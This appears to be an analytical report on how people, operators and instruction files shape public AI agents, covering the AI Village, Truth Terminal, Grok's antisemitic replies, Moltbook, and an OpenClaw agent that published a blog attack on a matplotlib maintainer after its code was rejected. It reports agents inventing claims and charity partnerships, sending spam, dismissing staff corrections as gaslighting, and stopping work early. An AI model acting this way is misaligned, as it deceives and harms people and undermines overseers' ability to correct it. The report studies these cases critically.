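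The share of off-goal actions would be a sensible measure for the Village, though researchers would have to leave out the holidays, when the agents had no goal. Another would be the number of requests for help per running hour. This count would include emails to the staff's help address, since requests in the chat might drop only because fewer people were there to answer.

They could also measure how long agents stayed stuck. In the merchandise competition, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, until a viewer pointed out that its store name was too long. Viewers also solved CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep bots out. Without viewers, agents might wander off task less but stay stuck for longer. Even if both effects were large, they could cancel out in a single progress score.

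The method also requires knowing when the chat closed to viewers, and the organisers give two different dates. Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says the chat closed to viewers midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to mid-July, and describes July to September as months with no humans in the chat.

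The earlier date would allow a much better comparison. According to AI Digest's timeline, the same four agents were in the Village from 23 May to 18 August, and they ran for two hours a day until 18 July. Researchers could compare the days just before and just after the closure while the agents, goal and hours stayed the same. They would still have only about 14 days of data, during which the agents naturally moved from setting up stores to advertising them. If staff closed the chat in August, they may have done so at almost the same time as three new models arrived.

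### What else changed

Over a longer period, many other things could produce a difference between the two sides of the closure, or hide one.

| What changed | When | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 arrived on 18 August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September | Newer agents may stay on task and need less help with or without viewers |
| Goals | The first two main goals lasted more than a month each; from mid-August most lasted a week | Agents have less time to wander away from a short goal, and some goals invite more wandering |
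| Running hours | Three hours a day from 18 July, four from 22 October | Weekly totals rise even if behaviour stays the same |
| Scaffold | At some point after mid-2025, the staff added a reminder of the goal to the system prompt and changed the memory routine | A reminder could reduce off-goal actions by itself |
| Memory | Agents kept their notes when the chat closed | Viewers' influence could fade over months instead of stopping |

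Researchers can correct for running hours by using rates, but correcting for better models is much harder. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and that GPT-5.2, which joined late in 2025, had not done so. Researchers who fit a line through the whole year could mistake that improvement for an effect of the closure. The effect is even harder to isolate because the staff closed the chat in response to agents becoming more independent, so the date of the closure depended partly on what researchers would want to measure.

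The agents kept wandering off task after the viewers had gone. According to the timeline's summary of a week in August, o3 spent the whole week searching for a spreadsheet when the goal was to complete as many games as possible. In September, agents abandoned a debating tournament to document supposed software bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to return to the debates. Viewers in the chat can't have been the immediate cause of either episode. Their earlier influence may still have persisted through memory, since o3 had been in the Village since April.

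Comparing the agents that arrived after the closure with the older ones doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The newcomers had no notes of their own about viewers, but they were also different models, and they shared a chat with agents that did have such notes. Tekofsky lists this problem among the project's limitations: the Village has one instance of each model, with one memory state, so observers can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from its history. She gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded so many interface errors in its memory that it came to treat its next wrong click as another bug, though nobody knows whether a copy without that memory would have done the same.

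The staff later added a second Claude Opus 4.5, which ran on a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith says they noticed no major difference in competence between the two over four months. This is weak evidence that the scaffold had little effect on competence, but equally competent agents can still have picked up different habits from different people.

### The same fundraiser without viewers

In April 2026, the staff repeated the Village's first goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money as possible for it. AI Digest (2026) told the agents in its opening message that their number was limited to make the two fundraisers more comparable. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025, when viewers could write to them, and $510 in 2026, after viewers were shut out of the chat.

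Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks donations fell mainly because people were less excited to follow along. Most donations in 2025 came from people watching the agents, and talking to them was part of the fun. An AI-run fundraiser was also less of a novelty by 2026. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents got worse at fundraising. The 2026 agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and Tekofsky considers their work more impressive. Closing the chat may have cost the charity money by making donors less interested, even if it did not change the agents' behaviour.

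The rules had also changed. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), which one of the agents posted during the campaign, mentions a strict staff rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. An agent that can't write to potential donors will find fewer of them, whether or not viewers are in the chat.

### How people still reached the agents

Staff could still post in the chat after it was closed to viewers. AI Digest's *Holiday* describes how, in August 2025, three of the agents struggled over two days to open an online form that o3 had made, before a staff member pasted the correct link into the chat. In the same week, the agents gained a way to ask people to do things for them in the physical world, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a photo of a garden.

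The staff send only a few steering messages each week, but even a few can affect a count of off-goal actions. Binksmith says the staff step in when there are technical faults or when agents are reasonably confused about the set-up. The staff also sometimes step in when agents have moved far from their goal, and sometimes leave them alone to see how far they will go. If the staff correct the agents one week and only watch the next, off-goal actions may rise even though the agents haven't changed. Steering can also be automatic. Kozobarich describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 that repeatedly stopped work early, in one case by 80 minutes, and resumed only after the scaffold sent it repeated nudges meant for idle agents.

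Strangers can still email the agents. Binksmith says that they rarely do, and that the agents often do not read the messages or act on them. But one email can have a large effect at the right moment. Before the closure, Larissa Schiavo saw an agent's post on Twitter the day before the event in the park and offered to help. She recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed her back 15 minutes later with a description of the job, and she hosted the event. In June 2026, the staff gave the agents another event to organise and assigned Schiavo to assist them, according to AI Digest (2026), so that project had human help even though the chat was closed.

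Some people influenced the agents unintentionally, by being annoyed with them. Late in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their benefits checker and a puzzle game. Most contained invented claims, though only dozens reached a real address. During a later goal to perform acts of kindness, agents sent unsolicited thank-you messages, which some recipients regarded as spam. One went to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, and Willison reproduces its effusive praise. Tekofsky says these events led the staff to tell agents not to send unsolicited messages. The recipients' reaction thus changed the standing instructions for every agent, including those that had never emailed them.

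### Were the later strategies the agents' own?

Binksmith writes that closing the chat made the staff confident that any strategies the agents pursued were their own invention. He then corrects this to "probably their own invention", since agents browse the web and receive email.

It is often plausible that nobody suggested a strategy to the agent while it was working on the goal. The staff sent few messages, and anyone can read them in the chat. Tekofsky says the agents' false claims about partnerships with charities arose without human prompting, and it would be odd for a visitor to have suggested them. It's much harder to show that a strategy would have appeared without any human influence, because that influence may have come weeks earlier or through a rule.

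The park event shows how easily people's ideas can be credited to agents. AI Digest let the agents choose their second goal, and they chose to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. But Binksmith had passed on viewers' suggestions beforehand, and AI Digest's record of the conversation includes both interactive fiction and a 100-person event, his favourite. He says the agents ended up gluing several suggestions together. They then spent around 14 days failing to find a venue, until he suggested a park. The agents combined the ideas, picked which park to use and did most of the work, but someone who saw only their announcements would have credited them with the ideas as well.

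This happened while the chat was open, but the same mistake is possible with later strategies. In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents did most of their promotion to other AI agents. No one seems to have told them to, so it looks like their own idea. Tekofsky links it to the previous week, which they had spent interacting with agents outside the Village. The staff's approval rule for outreach may also help explain it. By June 2026, at least, the rule did not cover messages to outside AIs, so writing to them was easier than writing to people. To find out how much the rule mattered, the staff could run the same fundraiser with approval required for messages to both people and AIs, or to neither.

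Human input can also have unintended effects. Kozobarich reports that agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. An agent later described this in a history of the Village as a formative moment, when the agents chose to trust their shared experience over what those in authority told them. A researcher who found an agent ignoring the staff might think it had become independent on its own, when the correction was part of the cause.

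So "probably" fairly describes who proposed a strategy, though each case needs checking. It is too strong as a claim that people had no part in the strategy.

### What the transcripts make possible

Such checks became much easier in 2026, when AI Digest opened the Village's records to researchers. The *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, 165,000 memory entries and more than a million steps of computer use, with screenshots. It also includes the dates of each goal and a log of changes to the scaffold. AI Digest tells researchers to read the log before they draw conclusions about behaviour over time. The date of the last viewer message should show when the chat closed to viewers.

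A researcher could trace the "dark overlord" role by finding the viewer's first message about it and every later message in which Opus used it. Opus's memory entries would show whether it wrote the role down and how long the note lasted as Opus condensed its memory. If Opus dropped the role while the note remained, Binksmith's request to stop may have overridden the note. If Opus never wrote the role down, it more likely picked it up from the recent chat.

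The staff have already traced one odd belief in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a long list of online discussions that it thought it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky found that it had originally marked them simply because the agents there were talking to themselves in circles. The alarming explanation appeared when Gemini condensed its notes, and no viewer had suggested it.

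Researchers should prefer the screenshots to the agents' own accounts where they can, because a study based on the agents' messages would repeat their errors. According to the AI-written summary of the merchandise competition, o3 made no sales and Gemini was unable to list any products. But AI Digest recorded that Binksmith announced eight orders for o3 and four for Gemini. He told the agents that o3 and Gemini had perhaps not checked their order pages lately.

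The public files include neither the raw logs of model calls, which contain the exact prompts, nor the scaffold's code. Researchers can see that a viewer's message came before an action, but often can't confirm that the message was still in the agent's context window when the agent acted. They also can't reproduce the original run exactly. AI Digest says it may release the logs separately to vetted researchers.

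Research on the AI Village so far has mostly been about things other than the closure of the chat. Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists guest posts on persuasion between agents and on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of compounding misalignment, along with grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further work on the data. None of the titles listed there mentions the closure. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a good subject for a study of its effects, because it joined in April 2025 and stayed after viewers were shut out.

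Even a careful study of these records would cover only one closure. Fellows on MATS's *AI Village*, a research fellowship project that Tekofsky supervises, can analyse the data or run their own version of the Village to test a hypothesis. In a new Village, they could keep the models, goals and running hours the same and open the chat to viewers on randomly chosen days.

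## How do operators steer a public bot?

While the AI Village chat was open, viewers could influence the agents only by writing to them. The operator of a public bot has more control over what appears under its name, and can approve or discard its outputs, edit its standing instructions, or send it a message that leads to a particular post. Followers see only the posts, so they often can't tell which of these methods the operator used.

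### Approving outputs: Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI-run account on X, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. It first posted on 17 June 2024 and had nearly 250,000 followers in October 2025, according to BBC Future's profile, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025). Ayrey made the bot by fine-tuning a Llama model, which means further training it on a smaller set of text. In an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says this text was perhaps 500 megabytes and recalls that the bot at first talked like him.

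Ayrey also describes choosing among the model's possible continuations of a text, picking out the salient parts and generating further completions from them. His taste therefore affects what followers read, even when the model writes every word.

A filter like this can make a bot's character appear to change while the model stays the same. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of its drafts is of type $k$, and that the operator approves a share $a_k$ of the drafts of that type. The share of published posts that are of type $k$ is then

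$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

In an invented example, a bot writes 1,000 drafts a month, of which 100 are mock prophecies and 900 are ordinary remarks. At first, the operator approves a tenth of each type, so 10% of the published posts are prophecies. The operator then notices that followers enjoy the prophecies and starts approving half of them. The bot now publishes 50 prophecies and 90 ordinary remarks a month, so prophecies make up 36% of its posts. Followers would think the bot was turning into a prophet, even though the mix of its drafts had not changed.

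But the drafts may soon change. When Ayrey picks a branch and has the model continue from it, he is doing more than filtering, because his choice becomes part of the text that the model reads next. Published posts can also return as input if the scaffold shows the model its recent posts and people's replies. A model that reads a history full of prophecies, followed by requests for more, will probably write more of them, so $p_k$ will rise as well as $q_k$. Ayrey told CIP that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls", and over a longer period developers may collect the posts as training data for other models.

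The audience may also affect which drafts get published. Crypto traders created and promoted a token called Goatseus Maximus in response to the bot's posts, and Truth Terminal's allocation came to be worth over a million dollars. One of the joke currencies based on its posts was worth more than $1 billion at its peak, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*. An operator who sees a theme attract that much attention has a reason to approve more posts about it. Ayrey says the model's humour persuaded him to act on its behalf, so its earlier outputs may have changed how he selects later ones.

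Researchers could separate these effects if they had the rejected drafts. Raters who don't know which drafts Ayrey published could compare early drafts with late ones. If the published posts had changed and the drafts had not, selection would be the cause. If the drafts had changed too, researchers could give the current model the prompts from the early months. If it returned to the old style, that would suggest that the change came from its prompts. If the difference remained, that would suggest that further training had changed its weights.

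### Editing instructions: Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X can tag it in a thread, and it replies publicly. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had added old instructions the company had stopped using. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

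Grok's replies from before and after the update could show that it made a difference, but not which of the added instructions was responsible. Every reply from those 16 hours came from a model that had read all of them. To find out more, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system and check what changes. In the simplest version, researchers run the bot on the same threads with the full instructions $S$, then again with one line $i$ missing, and compare how often it produces a hateful reply:

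$$\Delta_i = r(S) - r(S \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $r$ is the share of replies that are hateful. A large $\Delta_i$ means the line made a difference with all the other lines present.

Willison (2025) quotes xAI's findings, published through the Grok account, in which the company identified three lines from the bot's instructions. The first said that the bot was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

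So the users' posts and the instructions worked together. Invented numbers show what such a result could look like:

| Thread | Hateful replies with all the instructions | Hateful replies without the line about tone |
|---|---|---|
| Contains hateful posts | 40 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Contains no hateful posts | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

In this example, the line does harm only in threads with hateful users, who have little effect without it. Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" fits this pattern but leaves out that xAI's instructions had made the bot more compliant. People could also influence the bot without writing to it, because earlier posts in a thread may come from users who were only arguing with each other.

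Removing one line at a time can miss a cause, because if either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing. This matters for Grok because its published system prompt contained a similar instruction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told the bot over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that line was still in place on 8 July, xAI's results suggest that it wasn't sufficient by itself, since removing other lines made a difference, but it may still have been necessary. Testing this would take four versions of the instructions: one with only the published line, one with only the old lines, one with both, and one with neither.

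Ablating instructions also keeps the model fixed, so it can't show how much the model contributed. xAI said the update was independent of the language model behind Grok. But Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post from 12 July in which Musk says he spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both claims could be true, because the update may have triggered the replies even if another model might have written far fewer of them under the same instructions.

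xAI's explanation is more specific than most accounts of a bot's misbehaviour, but the company was investigating itself, and the findings that Willison quotes include no rates. Grok's later behaviour can't confirm them either. According to Engadget, xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the entire system, so any improvement could have come from several changes at once. xAI also began publishing the new system prompt, which lets outsiders examine later edits. To repeat the ablations, they would also need the old instructions, the same version of the model and the original threads.

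### Delegating a post: the matplotlib attack

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up long-running agents on their own machines. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this task to give beginners an easy start. The agent responded to the closure with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

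The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later, in an account that Shambaugh reproduces. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

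A message like this prompts a post without determining what it will say. The operator also gave up the chance to approve the post by telling the agent not to ask, after it had asked. The agent's standing instructions then matter more. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training.

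The public evidence supports some parts of the story much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was active for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in | Public activity data from GitHub, the site that hosts the code | Whether the operator sent private messages during that time |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | The operator's testimony | Nobody has published the private messages |
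| SOUL.md contained the lines quoted above | Copies posted by the operator and the agent, which match except that the agent's lacks the last few lines | Whether the operator invented the file, and who wrote each line |
| The operator corrected the agent only afterwards | The operator's testimony and a comment by the agent | When the correction came; Shambaugh considers the comment confused |

The denial needs some interpretation because the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not".

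Shambaugh personally estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked without the operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 59 hours of activity, day and night, are strong evidence against one person doing it all by hand, but much weaker evidence against a directed attack, because an operator could have typed the order in a few seconds and left the agent to do the rest. The agent's later apology and the lack of further attacks suggest that the operator didn't want to cause trouble, though a troll might have stopped when the story attracted so much attention.

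The apology is a change in behaviour that also needs explaining. On the day of the attack, the agent published a follow-up, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Its list of next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. The agent apologised within the same 59 hours. The operator claims to have told the agent "you should act more professional" after it reported negative feedback. That message could have produced the apology, but so could the feedback, which the agent had already read. To help tell these causes apart, we could find out when the operator sent the message, and give a copy of the agent only the feedback to see whether it apologises.

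The origin of SOUL.md is also unclear. Some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound as if a person wrote them, while others read like AI text. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added or changed. Agents can edit the file themselves, and the default version invites them to. This agent had spent time on Moltbook, where it read other agents' posts. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was partly a carried-over effect of that edit. If the agent wrote them without any human prompting, they were a self-generated change, although the invitation to edit came from people. A dated history of the file would show when each line appeared and might show who added it.

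Researchers could also test the lines by removing them, as xAI did with Grok's. One commentator whom Shambaugh quotes suspects the lines about being a god and championing free speech. Researchers could give copies of the agent the same rejection with the whole file, with either line missing, or with both missing. But the operator switched between models from several companies, and the AI Incident Database lists the model as unknown, so researchers would have to try several. They would also need many runs, because if the file led to an attack after one rejection in 50, a test with 50 rejections would produce no attacks more than a third of the time.

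### Varying personality, model and rules

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of configuration by running 13 OpenClaw agents on the live site Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One control agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had different personalities in SOUL.md, and four used other models. The remaining four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md, which either let them act freely or made them check each action first, and either kept their memory or wiped it between sessions. All 13 followed the same checklist for reading, commenting and posting.

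The researchers counted words, questions, hedges, phrases of disagreement such as "I'd push back" or "but", and the Moltbook communities each agent took part in.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Personality (four agents) | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
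| Rules and memory (four agents) | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality has the strongest effect on how an agent writes. Their figures show that a short text file can greatly change an agent's style, even while other agents are replying to it. The ranking is less certain, because it depends on which personalities they chose. "Oracle", the agent with nine words per post, had instructions to speak rarely but with surety. Without Oracle, the longest average post length among the personality agents is about three times the shortest, compared with a little over twice among the five models, including the control's. With milder personalities, the model could have had the strongest effect.

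The paper also attributes the control agent's wide range of communities to its default instructions rather than its model, but the results suggest that the model mattered. The four agents with other models had the same files as the control agent, yet two of them, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, never left the General community.

But even that comparison is confounded, because the message that started each session differed between groups. It told the control and personality agents to engage according to their SOUL.md personality, the agents with modified rules to follow AGENTS.md, and the agents with other models only to engage with the platform. For example, all four agents with modified rules disagreed less than the control, which might be because of the rules or because the message hadn't reminded them of their personality. Comparisons within a group avoid this problem.

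One agent per condition is too few, as the memory results show. Among the agents that had to check their actions, the one without memory visited 11 communities and the one with memory visited four. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory doesn't become attached to particular communities. But among the agents that could act freely, the one without memory visited five and the one with memory visited eight. Memory may have opposite effects depending on the other rules, or the numbers may mostly reflect chance. A single early post that attracts replies can shape an agent's whole week, since answering them is on its checklist. Running several agents with identical files would have shown how much they differ by chance. OpenClaw also keeps a continuous session for each agent, so wiping the memory files may not have removed everything from earlier visits.

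The experiment didn't test each personality on each model, so it can't show whether a combative personality has a stronger effect on one model than on another. Rate limits and failed verification puzzles kept some activity from appearing in public, and the researchers sometimes restarted sessions by hand. They didn't let the agents edit SOUL.md because of what happened to Shambaugh, but propose allowing it in a later study to see how the files change.

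None of the measures covers harm to people. Studying that would require situations in which an agent might harm someone, such as after its code change is rejected. Such a study could test the line in the default SOUL.md that instructs agents to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public". MJ Rathbun's file has no such line. It forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and adds that "Everything else is fair game".

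## How much of what Moltbook agents posted came from their owners?

Wilson and colleagues wrote the files of their 13 Moltbook agents themselves, so they knew what each agent had been told. The other agents on the site belonged to strangers. Anyone could read what these agents posted, but outsiders could not see their files or the private messages their owners sent them. (The owners are operators in this report's terms.)

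Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posted about being conscious, announced a religion based on crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule so that it can read the feed and decide whether to post, comment or vote. Owners can also tell their agents at any time to post something. According to Li, soon after the launch the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media found that people could use it to post as any agent, bypassing the agent itself. The database also showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million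 agents.

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of 228,684 posts, adds that people could use their own programs to post through agents' accounts. It describes two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A post under an agent's name could therefore come from the agent on its schedule, from the agent at its owner's request, or from a person posting without the agent. Some of the most famous posts may not have existed. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that were not on the site.

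### Using the timing of posts

Li tried to separate owners from schedules by looking at when agents posted. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at regular intervals, while an owner may send it a prompt at any time. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the mean gap and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the gaps typically are from the mean. If all the gaps are equal, the CoV is 0. Li reads a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced.

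The data cover 14 days, 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents. Li requires at least five posts to classify an agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Li classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

These are shares of agents, and the shares of posts could be quite different. The median autonomous agent posted 11.3 times a day and the median human-influenced agent 5.0 times, so the autonomous agents probably wrote more than 15.3% of the posts. The 11.3 figure is also odd, because Li says Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks, which allows six checks a day. Many of the "autonomous" agents must have followed a different schedule, posted more than once per check, or run on somebody's script.

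Some invented examples, which are not from Li's paper, show how the method can go wrong:

| What happens | Gaps in hours | CoV | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent posts every four hours, and its owner prompts one extra post | 4, 1, 3, 4, 4 | About 0.4 | Autonomous |
| An agent posts every four hours, but its owner's laptop is off for a day | 4, 4, 4, 28, 4, 4 | Over 1.1 | Human-influenced |
| An agent checks every four hours and posts at one check in ten, at random | 40 on average | About 0.95 | In between |
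| An owner's script posts the owner's own manifestos every four hours | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | Autonomous |

The agent that posts at one check in ten shows a general problem. Suppose an agent checks the site on a perfect schedule and posts at each check with probability $p$, independently of the other checks. The number of checks from one post to the next then has mean $1/p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, so

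$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

The CoV is below 0.5 only if $p$ is above 0.75, so an agent that posts only when it has something to add will never look autonomous in the long run, even if its owner has forgotten about it. With only a few gaps to measure, chance can easily push its CoV above 1. Moltbook's March edit to its checklist discouraged routine posting, which probably made the agents look more human by this measure.

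The manifestos illustrate another problem with relying on timing, which can at best reveal when a person intervened. Much of an owner's influence comes earlier. If an owner writes in SOUL.md that the agent is the prophet of a new religion and then leaves it alone, the agent may preach every four hours with a CoV near 0. The preaching would be a carried-over effect of the owner's edit. 10a Labs describes Moltbook agents as "closer to directed personas than independent actors", because people write the files that define their beliefs and posting rules.

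In another part of the paper, Li treats regular timing as a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all those collected by 5 February, and almost all of them came on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which Li takes as evidence of one person running a script. Li acknowledges that the comments were more varied than usual and that this counts against a single operator. The classification leaves out comments, but owners can also run scripts that write posts.

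Li acknowledges that the method lacks ground truth, which would be a set of posts already labelled by whether a person prompted them. Owners could also imitate a regular posting schedule. Agents that posted irregularly were no more likely than regular ones to show signs of human involvement in their content, such as promotional language, and their owners' X accounts looked no different. Li concludes that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence, but timing may instead be a poor measure of it.

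*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) instead looks for agents that posted too fast for a person to have typed the text. An agent called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. A program must have submitted it, and a language model very probably wrote it. The speed is stronger evidence of this than a regular schedule, but it doesn't rule out the owner's influence. In another comment, Dominus wrote that when its owner finds it repeating a mistake, they "update my memory files together".

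### What happened when the site went offline?

Li has no labelled posts to check against, so he relies mainly on a natural experiment. The breach took Moltbook offline, and when the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first.

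It isn't clear where 36.9% comes from, since the paper's overall figure is 54.8%. The paper also gives the opposite account of who returned first. It reports that 47.9% of agents were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, and explains that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The two explanations contradict each other, although both percentages could be right because one covers six hours and the other several days. Li counts both patterns as support for the method.

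A quick return mostly shows that an owner was paying attention. One owner might reconnect an agent within an hour and then let it post on its own schedule for a week, while another might take three days to reconnect it and then dictate every post.

The outage may also have made agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one interruption of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. Its CoV is about 1.1, so it counts as human-influenced even though nobody prompted it. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't describe removing the outage.

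If the gap from the shutdown stayed in the data, the test is partly circular. Only agents that posted both before and after the shutdown have that long gap in their records, so the early returners would look more irregular than average whether or not people were prompting them. Li could avoid this by classifying agents only on their posts from before the shutdown, and then checking which came back first.

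The same gap may help explain why the share of autonomous agents varies so much with the period. It was 9.2% around the time of the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February, but 15.3% over the full 14 days. New agents were also joining, and an agent has less time to show irregularity in a few days than in two weeks.

Even the length of the outage is uncertain. The paper's timestamps run from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, about 68 hours. Elsewhere the paper dates the start to 1 February, which would give about 44 hours. But it also counts 101 comments from the four prolific accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline with either start date. If the gap was 68 hours, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the perfectly regular agent rises to about 1.6.

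The 12 February version of the paper extends an earlier analysis that covered ten days. Li says in a note that the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and that errors may remain.

### Who started the viral themes?

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each one, he found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. He counted the theme as probably human-seeded if the author of that post or comment had a CoV above 1.0, or if the theme's share of content fell by more than half after the shutdown.

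| Theme | First author's timing | Share before and after the shutdown | Fall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, 4.0% | 2.5 times | Human-seeded |
| "Crustafarianism" | Irregular | 0.51%, 0.18% | 2.9 times | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not given | 2.5 times | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43%, 0.06% | 7.2 times | Human-seeded |
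| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 17.2%, 4.4% | 3.9 times | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75%, 0.48% | 1.6 times | Mixed |

The paper stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is less telling than it seems, because few agents counted as autonomous in the first place. If the four classified first authors were a random draw from all the classified agents, the chance that none of them would be autonomous is

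$$(1 - 0.153)^4 \approx 0.51$$

The result would be about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

The first author to use a keyword may also have done little to make the theme popular. The keywords for consciousness include "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. About an hour later, Dominus asked whether it was experiencing anything when it learned or just executing instructions. Lewis quotes a newcomer who credited Dominus with a "76-comment existential spiral". If the theme became popular that way, we can learn little about it from the timing of the agent that wrote about error correction.

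The falls are also hard to interpret. Talk of "my human" fell more than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people, but he attributes this talk to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". So a theme can fall sharply even if owners haven't stopped prompting it. The novelty may have worn off, or different agents may have come back after the shutdown.

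The same instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an AI, which could easily lead to posts about consciousness. OpenClaw's default files may have contributed too. Lewis quotes the default SOUL.md as opening with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The developers of the site and of OpenClaw wrote or approved these texts, which reached thousands of agents whose owners may never have mentioned consciousness to them.

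Some owners clearly prompted their agents to post. The newcomer who mentioned Dominus wrote that its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. By the agent's account, he didn't tell it what to say, and MJ Rathbun's operator claims to have worked in much the same way. Li's categories don't cover this mixture. His conclusion that people started most of the viral themes is plausible, but his evidence would look much the same if site instructions, default files and chance had produced many of them.

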